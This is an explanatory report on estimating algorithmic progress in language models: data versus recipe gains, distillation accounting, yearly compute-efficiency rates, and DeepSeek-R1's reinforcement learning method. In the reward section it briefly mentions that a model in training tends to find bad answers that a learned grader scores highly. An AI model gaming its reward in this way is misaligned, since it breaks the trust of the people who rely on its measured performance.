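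All the runs used the same tokeniser and text length. At each budget, Patel and Han varied the model's size and used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best size. Loss is a valid measure here because the corpus does not change. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
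|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The post's headline figure, that data contributed 3.24 times more than recipes, is 12.0 divided by 3.7. By the logarithmic measure that Gundlach and colleagues used to divide credit, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains.

The last row of the table, which compounds the post's yearly figure over six years, makes the result harder to interpret. If the gains multiplied, newer data and a newer recipe together would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured gain is about 15, with an error range of roughly 11 to 20. Taken at face value, this means a developer who already had the 2025 corpus would gain only about 25 percent more from the 2025 recipe. Patel and Han call the data and recipe improvements mostly independent, because a simple sum of the two effects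 explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But effects can add up in scores without multiplying in compute, especially if the smallest models score barely better than guessing. The MIT group found a similar shortfall when it combined changes to the architecture.

Patel and Han caution that their largest budget is two million times smaller than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They suspect that small models gain more from clean data because they have little capacity to waste, whereas a large model can benefit even from a lot of mediocre text. They add that leading developers train on far more text than is best for training compute alone, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, which leaves them less text to spare. Running short of text is hardly a concern at 10¹⁹ FLOP, because at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need only about 6 billion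 tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that.

In the recipe experiments, the researchers could tune only a few settings, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars. Experiments on small models also cannot measure what the researchers think was the main value of better recipes, which was to make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory.

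Surprisingly, the Pile, a corpus whose 22 sources include medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test would probably have ranked the corpora differently.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge had made the broader claim a year earlier, in "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress" (August 2025). Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and a remainder they call algorithmic, and he argues that most of this remainder in recent years is better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, which he says is built and trained almost exactly like Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI,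 which each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI developers.

Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposed testing old and new training recipes on old and new data, and said he would bet heavily that the data matters more. Patel and Han have since run a small version of that experiment and found that it did.

Older datasets give his argument much less support. In DataComp-LM, a large comparison of training sets by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues used this result to estimate that better datasets improved efficiency by at most a factor of 3. DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold gain for its own new corpus, DCLM-Baseline.

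These figures are compatible if most of the improvement came late, when developers began to filter with trained classifiers. The factor of 3 would then cover the years when they filtered with simple rules, and the factor of 10 or 12 would cover the move to the newer corpora. The DataComp-LM budgets are 10 to 1,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest, so the gain from data does not seem to disappear as soon as models grow.

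Modern corpora still differ in how well they train models. *Physics of Language Models* cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The model trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tasks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the gain from the paper's proposed architecture.

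Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a long online comment, points out that DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 matched two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common-sense reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three involved distillation or text aimed at benchmarks, and the comment treats the result as evidence of unexplained algorithmic skill. A reply notes that Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books. That difference could explain the gap just as well, as could better tuning at DeepMind, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

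The debate began with *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay in which Steven Byrnes tries to explain how nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, better learning algorithms 5, cheaper hardware 6, and more efficient use of the hardware 2.5. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, but he did so before Patel and Han published, and his split between data and algorithms is not far from theirs.

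Epoch AI agrees that data probably explains most of the recent gains but is not sure the figures support this, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. This objection is weaker than it looks, because those studies still include models trained on filtered web text, and Patel and Han measured the effect of filtering.

Millidge is probably right, then, about public pretraining recipes and benchmark scores since 2019. But the evidence favours architecture for loss, and for the longer period that includes the change from LSTMs to Transformers. He also concedes that "quality" here means a close match to the tasks that developers measure, and he expects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. So part of the saving applies only to the tasks a developer had in mind when choosing the data.

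### Who pays for the teacher?

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

Learning from a stronger model can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a smaller one, but the stronger model has to be trained first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. Training both models therefore took 103 percent of BERT's compute.

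Epoch AI warns that a distilled model shows up in the statistics as a large efficiency gain, because the usual count of training compute covers only the student. The size of the gain depends on how much of the teacher's compute one includes. In a hypothetical example, reaching a certain score without a teacher takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A student reaches it with 5 × 10²² FLOP, after the teacher has used another 5 × 10²² FLOP to write the training text. Training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

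| Compute charged to the student | Total (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 5 × 10²² | 20 |
| Also the writing of the text | 1 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Also 1% of the teacher's training | 3 × 10²³ | 3.3 |
| Also 10% of the teacher's training instead of 1% | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |

If more than 4.5 percent of the teacher's training compute is counted toward the student, training without a teacher would have taken less compute. The right share depends on the question being asked. A company that has already built the teacher to sell access to it can ignore the compute used to train it and count the full tenfold saving. If the company expects to train 100 students, it is reasonable to count 1 percent of the teacher's training compute toward each. An estimate of how much less compute it takes to reach this score from scratch should include all of the teacher's training compute or leave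 out distilled models. The same choice arises with synthetic text, since another model had to write it.

### Catching up and going further

The company that trains the student need not be the one that trained the teacher. A competitor with access to the teacher's outputs can train on them and reach a similar level with a small fraction of the original compute. Epoch AI thinks this may partly explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months, though it doubts that distillation explains all such catching up.

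The leading developer gains much less from distillation. Ordinary algorithmic progress lets a company with 10²⁵ FLOP train a better model than it could before. If the best existing teacher also took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation lets the company make a model of about the same ability with less compute, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not make higher capabilities possible with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, and the teacher has no answers to problems it cannot solve. The teacher's ability is not an exact ceiling, since in small experiments a student of the same size as its teacher has reached a slightly lower loss. Still, a single number for effective compute does not distinguish a multiplier that applies only below the level of the best existing model from one that also applies above it.

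To go further, a developer has to add something that the teacher's ordinary outputs lack. The developer can use more compute to train a new, larger teacher, or bring in work by human experts. Forethought observes that data quality has so far improved mostly by extracting the best of what people already know, and expects further gains to be harder once models pass that level. Developers then have to create better examples than any that exist. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a long time and train it on the result, so that the same model, given more time, acts as the teacher. Another is to set problems whose answers a program can check, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

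## How fast the required training compute falls each year

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by training old and new networks themselves. Doing the same for large language models would cost far too much, so most estimates of the yearly rate are observational. Researchers collect the release dates, training compute and performance of models that others have already trained, and work out how much less compute the later models needed for the same result.

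Researchers usually report the rate as a factor per year. If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. It halves about every 7.6 months at a factor of 3, every 3.6 months at a factor of 10 and every 2 months at a factor of 60. Estimates for language models cover this whole range, and the differences compound. Over two years, a factor of 3 per year reduces the required compute 9-fold, and a factor of 60 reduces it 3,600-fold.

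### One formula for a decade of models

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper behind the 22,000-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their co-authors gathered test results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, date, number of parameters N and number of training tokens D.

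They started from Hoffmann's loss formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

Loss = A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates in the value of parameters and data. The fitting procedure finds the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the recorded ones. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the required compute falls at a rate equal to the sum of the two growth rates. For example, if the value of a parameter doubled every 24 months and the value of a token doubled every 12, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

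The group compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval on updated data and got 1.5 to 64, with the central estimate unchanged.

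Because the rate is uncertain, the accumulated gain is even more uncertain. The 22,000-fold figure extends the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and implies that the required compute halved about every 7.5 months. With a halving time of 8.4 months, the gain would be about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the original interval give gains of 190-fold and 17 million-fold. The paper acknowledges that its data contain no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold. The estimate also covers only pretraining.

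### Following one level of capability

The other, simpler method is to pick a level of capability and find the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. On a chart of compute against release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the slope of a line through these models gives the yearly factor.

Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The models he studied date from March 2023 to September 2025, and he fitted a separate line for each five-point step on the index.

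The lines give very different rates. The required compute fell 9-fold a year for a score of 20, 210-fold for 25 and about 30,000-fold for 45. The median line gives a factor of 16. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, using weights he chose himself that favoured levels with more models on the line. This gave a factor of 57, which the title rounds to "60×".

The line for a score of 45 accounts for most of the difference between the median of 16 and the weighted mean of 57. Without it, the weighted mean is about 25. That line covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3 came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, and Scher agrees that nobody made an algorithmic advance of that size in a week. When he removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed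 at 16, so the median is the better summary. Scher had previously assumed a factor of 3, but his overall guess for the next year is now 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

### A common scale for many benchmarks

Because single benchmarks saturate quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many of them into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, following the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to single benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Researchers can use the scale to compare two models even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark.

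The next step relates capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, the group compared larger and smaller models within three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each trained with a single recipe, and averaged the slopes to get 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln F from each leading model's capability to get its b, which rose by 0.297 a year. A year of recipe improvements therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

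Because k appears inside an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimate. The k of 0.20 for LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4, while the k of 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the estimates from the three families range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues cannot explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs and trust it less, but they found no strong reason to leave it out. Scher objects that k is based on only 12 models, all from one company.

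Other methods applied to the same capability scores gave quite different answers, with central estimates that varied about sevenfold. When the group estimated k from all models with known compute, the factor was 2.7. The group expects this to be too low, because newer models have both more compute and better recipes, and the calculation attributes some of the recipes' gains to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 40. The group considers this less reliable, since compute and recipes improved together and their effects are hard to separate in a regression. The line method gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of 10.

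Anson Ho, who led both papers, wrote in his February 2026 Epoch AI essay *AI software progress* that he thinks the required training compute falls by a factor of about 10 each year once post-training compute is included. His 80 percent interval is 2 to 50, and he says his answer might change from day to day. As a separate check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This suggests a factor of 2 to 5.

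| Estimate | Data | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Leading models, distilled ones excluded | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Capability, compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| MIRI, median line | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 | Single lines from 2 to 30,000 |
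| MIRI, weighted mean | The same lines | 57 | The same |
| MIRI, Scher's overall guess | The lines and earlier studies | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | Earlier studies, all training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho himself points out a problem with a factor of 10 a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe when the two models have such similar designs. Better data and scale-dependent gains could explain part of the difference. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up recently, in which case it would be wrong to project the factor of 10 back to 2019.

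### Catch-up and frontier progress

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. One is what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once a model has reached it. Another is progress at the frontier, which is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring frontier progress requires a counterfactual, such as how well a developer would have done with the compute of 2025 and the methods of 2023.

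If better methods cut the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, the two rates would be equal. They differ when a method helps only below the level of the best existing model, as distillation mostly does. Later developers also know that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how the first developer reached it. Catch-up should therefore usually be faster, but Scher notes that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a modest improvement in method there could be worth a very large amount of compute.

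Scher's lines and the line method in the Rosetta Stone paper both measure catch-up. That paper's main estimate of 6 is the closest to a frontier rate, because it follows the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. Companies often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain, but including all the distilled models only changed the estimate to about 5. The 2024 formula assumes the catch-up and frontier rates are the same. Ho's factor of 10 is formally a catch-up rate, because he defines progress as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability, but he also uses it to discuss how fast the frontier could advance.

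The catch-up rate matters most to governments that want to control dangerous AI by limiting training compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites the range of 3 to 60 and explains that any such limit has to come down as training becomes more efficient. Eventually developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. If regulators set a limit today, the compute needed to match a model trained at that limit would fall to a hundredth of it in just over four years at a factor of 3 a year, or in about 13 months at a factor of 60.

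Forecasters of the best models need the frontier rate because they multiply it by the growth in compute. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year with investment that grows 2.5-fold, and cites a factor of 6 for algorithms. Multiplying the three gives a total above 22, but the paper adopts a "conservative" total of 10. That implies a factor of only about 2.7 for algorithms, which is the rate in the 2024 paper.

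The multiplication also assumes that algorithms and compute make separate contributions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to that of economists measuring productivity, who credit better technology with any growth that the measured inputs do not explain. The paper argues that the assumption fails because past algorithmic progress has mainly helped large training runs. In its extreme example, better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to use them, so progress looks fast while budgets grow and eventually stops if they stop growing.

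### When better laboratories train larger models

The 2024 formula separates the effect of compute from the effect of time by comparing larger and smaller models released at about the same time and attributing the difference in their loss to size. If every model released in 2022 had used the same compute and every model released in 2023 had used ten times as much, it would be impossible to tell whether scale or better methods had lowered the loss.

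Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that those models also come from laboratories whose methods differ in quality. If the laboratories with the most compute and data also have the best methods, some of the benefit of those methods is attributed to size, and the estimate of yearly progress is too low. But a laboratory with better methods might spend less because it can still release the leading model. Large models would then tend to have worse methods, so the formula would underestimate the effect of size and overestimate progress. Grok 3 looks like an example of such a large model, if the compute estimates are right. Whitfill does not claim to know which pattern is more common.

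He simulated the effect with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend heavily on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Whitfill also offers a rough check on the real estimate. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data, while the 2024 paper's fit gives about 0.04. The formula divides a time coefficient by this exponent to find the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine would reduce a yearly factor of 2.7 to about 1.12, and the required compute would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Ho calls this "potentially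 quite a devastating rebuttal".

The ninefold figure is much less convincing than the general argument. The experimental exponent of 0.37 describes only the loss above a floor, which is the loss that training cannot remove. The preferred formula in the 2024 paper has no floor, so its exponent of 0.04 has to describe the total loss, which falls much more slowly. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, Hoffmann's constants imply that more data lowers the total loss about as slowly as an exponent of 0.07 would, so the missing floor could explain most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. Leaving out the floor should also shrink the time coefficient, and the two errors would then largely cancel in the estimated halving time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that adding a floor made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls the comparison a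 first pass and says that the results could differ for many other reasons.

The Rosetta Stone paper avoids part of the problem because it estimates the value of compute within model families that share a recipe. But it applies the value from Meta's models to every other company's models. Whitfill prefers to solve the problem with experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the method themselves, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a very small scale.

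### Missing compute and targeted benchmarks

The line method is weak in a different way, because each line depends on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about a fifth of the training compute. That one comparison, extended over a year, implies that the required compute falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

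Errors in the compute estimates do not average out either, because the method selects the model with the least compute at each level. A model whose compute is badly underestimated therefore joins the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave factors of around 200 until he corrected wrong entries for a couple of models. Undisclosed compute causes a related problem at the start of a line. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may well have used less compute, but Scher had no usable estimate for it, so the line started at Grok 3 and was steeper. If developers also hide the compute of efficient later models, the line becomes less steep.

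Newer models may score well partly because their developers trained them for the tests. To check, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks for which leading companies had published scores and from benchmarks for which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but if targeting had added 0.12 to the newest models over two years, the yearly rise in b would fall from about 0.30 to 0.24 and the factor from 6 to about 4. The test also cannot detect training that helps on benchmarks in general but not in ordinary use.

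### Agreement by coincidence

Several published rates are close to 3 or 4. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that the agreement among three of them is a coincidence because they measure different things. The three are the 2024 paper's 3, Amodei's guess of about 4, and a 3 from another study by Gundlach and colleagues, on the price of using AI models.

Byrnes thinks the 2024 figure mostly reflects the widening gap between Transformers and LSTMs as compute budgets grow. The price study measures how much the cost of running a model of a given quality falls, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes accepts its result but attributes it mainly to distillation, because small models improve whenever a better teacher becomes available. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much compute it takes to train a leading model.

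Amodei's figure puzzles Byrnes most. A factor of 4 each year for seven years would come to about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes can account for only a small part of that. He suspects double counting. For example, a company's chips might run at 60 percent of their peak speed, then fall to 40 percent when the company buys more chips, because the larger network is harder to coordinate. If engineers bring utilisation back to 60 percent, the company may regard their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outside analyst who multiplies that gain by the growth in the number of chips would count the same improvement twice. Estimates based on FLOP avoid this error because they count the operations in the training run, however fast the chips perform them.

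Amodei's guess can be read more simply as a yearly factor that has risen over time. He mentions a factor of 1.68 from 2020, which is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, then says that progress has probably sped up and that the number "today" may be about 4. Byrnes rejects this reading as too generous, but it fits Amodei's words better than a constant factor of 4 over seven years does.

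Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He says he has never trained a language model, and several components of the estimate are guesses. The estimate also leaves out gains from newer data. Multiplying his annual factor of about 1.3 by Patel and Han's 1.51 for newer data gives about 2, the bottom of Ho's interval, though the two gains may not fully multiply.

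The higher estimates from 2025 and 2026 are not independent either. Scher and the Rosetta Stone group both used Epoch AI's compute estimates, and Ho drew on both studies for his judgement. If those compute estimates share an error, all three figures could be wrong in the same direction.

### Newer work, and a boundary that barely moved

Later publications have not settled on a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, citing a 2024 study. This range closely matches the interval in the 2024 paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, still cites the 8.4-month halving time for language models. It also gives an estimate of 9 months for image recognition, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

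*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that the better models reach at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to earlier generations of models and tested it on later ones. The boundary still held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of later models below it was within about 2 percentage points of the expected share. It kept advancing only in mathematical reasoning.

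This result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for any given task. If requirements were falling that fast for every task, many later models should have passed the old boundary. But Zhang and colleagues count how many models pass the boundary, while the line method tracks only the few that needed the least compute. A small group of very efficient models could produce a steep line and hardly change the share of models below the boundary. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rapid improvement in typical models than against rapid catch-up by the best developers. It also suggests that the rate depends on the task, and mathematics is one of the main areas where developers apply reasoning training.

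### Why these trends cannot isolate reasoning

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models began rising faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. The rate went from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the change came several months before the first reasoning models, and the detection method also found an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Compute, data and distillation were also changing over the same period, and a trend over time shows only their combined effect.

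Isolating the contribution of reasoning training requires knowing how much compute it used, which developers rarely publish. Scher's figures generally cover only pretraining. He believes post-training added less than 10 percent to the compute for most of his models, but says Grok 4 used a lot. Leaving that compute out makes a reasoning model look more efficient than it was. The only yearly rate for post-training that Epoch AI found is in Anthropic's safety policy, which gives an "informal estimate" of a factor of 3 without explaining it. Ho and Arden Berg's tenfold figure for reasoning describes a single change, so it cannot provide a yearly trend.

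Differences in inference compute cause another problem. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest setting, where they write the most text before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with a long chain of thought and 41 without one, though its training compute was the same. The line method would therefore place one model at two levels of training efficiency, when the whole difference comes from inference compute.

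Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out 7.5 months later and took about a tenth as much compute to train. Using a chain of thought, it clearly beat the older model, but the two base models were already about equal before post-training. In this pair, more efficient pretraining accounts for the tenfold saving in compute, while post-training and longer reasoning account for the newer model's lead. The newer model also cost more to use despite its smaller size, because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token.

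## How reasoning training works and how much compute it takes

Calculating how much compute reasoning training saves requires knowing how much it uses, which most developers keep secret. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, and then trained R1 in several stages. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3.

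### One step of reinforcement learning

The training problems have answers that a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether one is right. It also did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find bad answers that such a grader scores highly.

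DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes several solutions, each with its own chain of thought. The solutions differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Once the program has checked the answers, GRPO calculates an advantage for each solution, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

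Advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two solutions in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. A correct solution's advantage is larger when fewer solutions in the group are correct. It would be about 2.65 if only one of the eight were correct, but only 0.38 if seven were.

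Training then changes the parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. All the tokens in a solution share its advantage, so if a chain of thought reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, the update reinforces that step too. Many samples are needed to average out these errors.

Two further terms in the GRPO formula limit how far the updates go. DeepSeek generated 8,192 solutions at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so by the later updates the model had changed slightly since generating them. The first term compares how likely the current and older models are to generate a given solution, and stops raising a good solution's probability once it has risen past a limit. The second is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

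The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. That network has to score unfinished solutions, which is hard when the model may later correct a mistake and start again. GRPO replaces the second network with the group average, which saves memory and compute. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in accuracy, so GRPO's main advantages are these savings and easier tuning.

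Each update to R1-Zero used 32 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. After 10,400 updates, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew much longer, although the reward depended only on the answer and on putting the reasoning between the right markers.

### Why the base model has to be good already

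If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, they all get the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. The same is true if all eight are right, so the useful problems are those that the model solves only some of the time.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 15 percent of its attempts, close to R1-Zero's initial average on AIME. A group of 16 attempts has a 93 percent chance of containing at least one correct solution. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.16 percent. At 512 attempts per update, it would produce a correct solution about once every 20 updates, and nearly all the compute would go into attempts from which it learns nothing.

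In DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, and they recommend using large base models.

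Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the same paper, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3 percent on AIME after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9 percent for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. A small model can evidently learn this way if its earlier training has taught it enough mathematics to succeed occasionally. *A technical report on Composer 2*, by Rush, gives related evidence from the coding company Cursor, where lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning.

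The pretraining text may also have contained worked reasoning. DeepSeek says V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages in its corpus contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add these deliberately. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face says he cannot be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thinks replications by other laboratories make it unlikely that R1's training method needs them.

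Reasoning training is therefore a poor substitute for pretraining when the base model is weak. It can match the effect of multiplying pretraining compute only if the model has already had enough pretraining to get some answers right.

### Why generating solutions takes so long

Generating the solutions should take fewer operations than training on them. By the rules in the first section, the model uses 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. The reference copy uses another 2 to process the same token.

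Generating solutions usually takes most of the chips' time. A model training on an existing text can process all the tokens at once, but when it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so a solution of 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 passes through the model, one after another. In each pass the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory and do very little arithmetic with them. Developers use the chips more efficiently by generating many solutions together, but a few very long ones can delay the whole batch.

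DeepSeek's engineers sped this up in several ways. Their model drafted several tokens ahead and checked the draft, which shortened the wait for the longest solutions. They also placed extra copies of the busiest experts on the chips and ran the answer checks while the model was still generating other solutions.

Reasoning training also gives the model little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text and is corrected on every one, whereas in GRPO a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens gets a single reward, which is often the same as the rest of its group's.

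### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Before reinforcement learning starts, a developer can raise the model's success rate by fine-tuning it on reasoning traces, which are written examples of a chain of thought followed by an answer. The model learns to predict the tokens of each trace, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. This teaches it the general form of a long solution, including how to check a result or abandon a failed approach.

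DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit the model. People who write out a solution tend to omit their false starts and checks. R1-Zero learned to reason without examples, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with what it calls a cold start. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote these in a more natural style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct reasoning traces, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 other examples for a second round of fine-tuning. A last round of reinforcement learning covered reasoning and general helpfulness.

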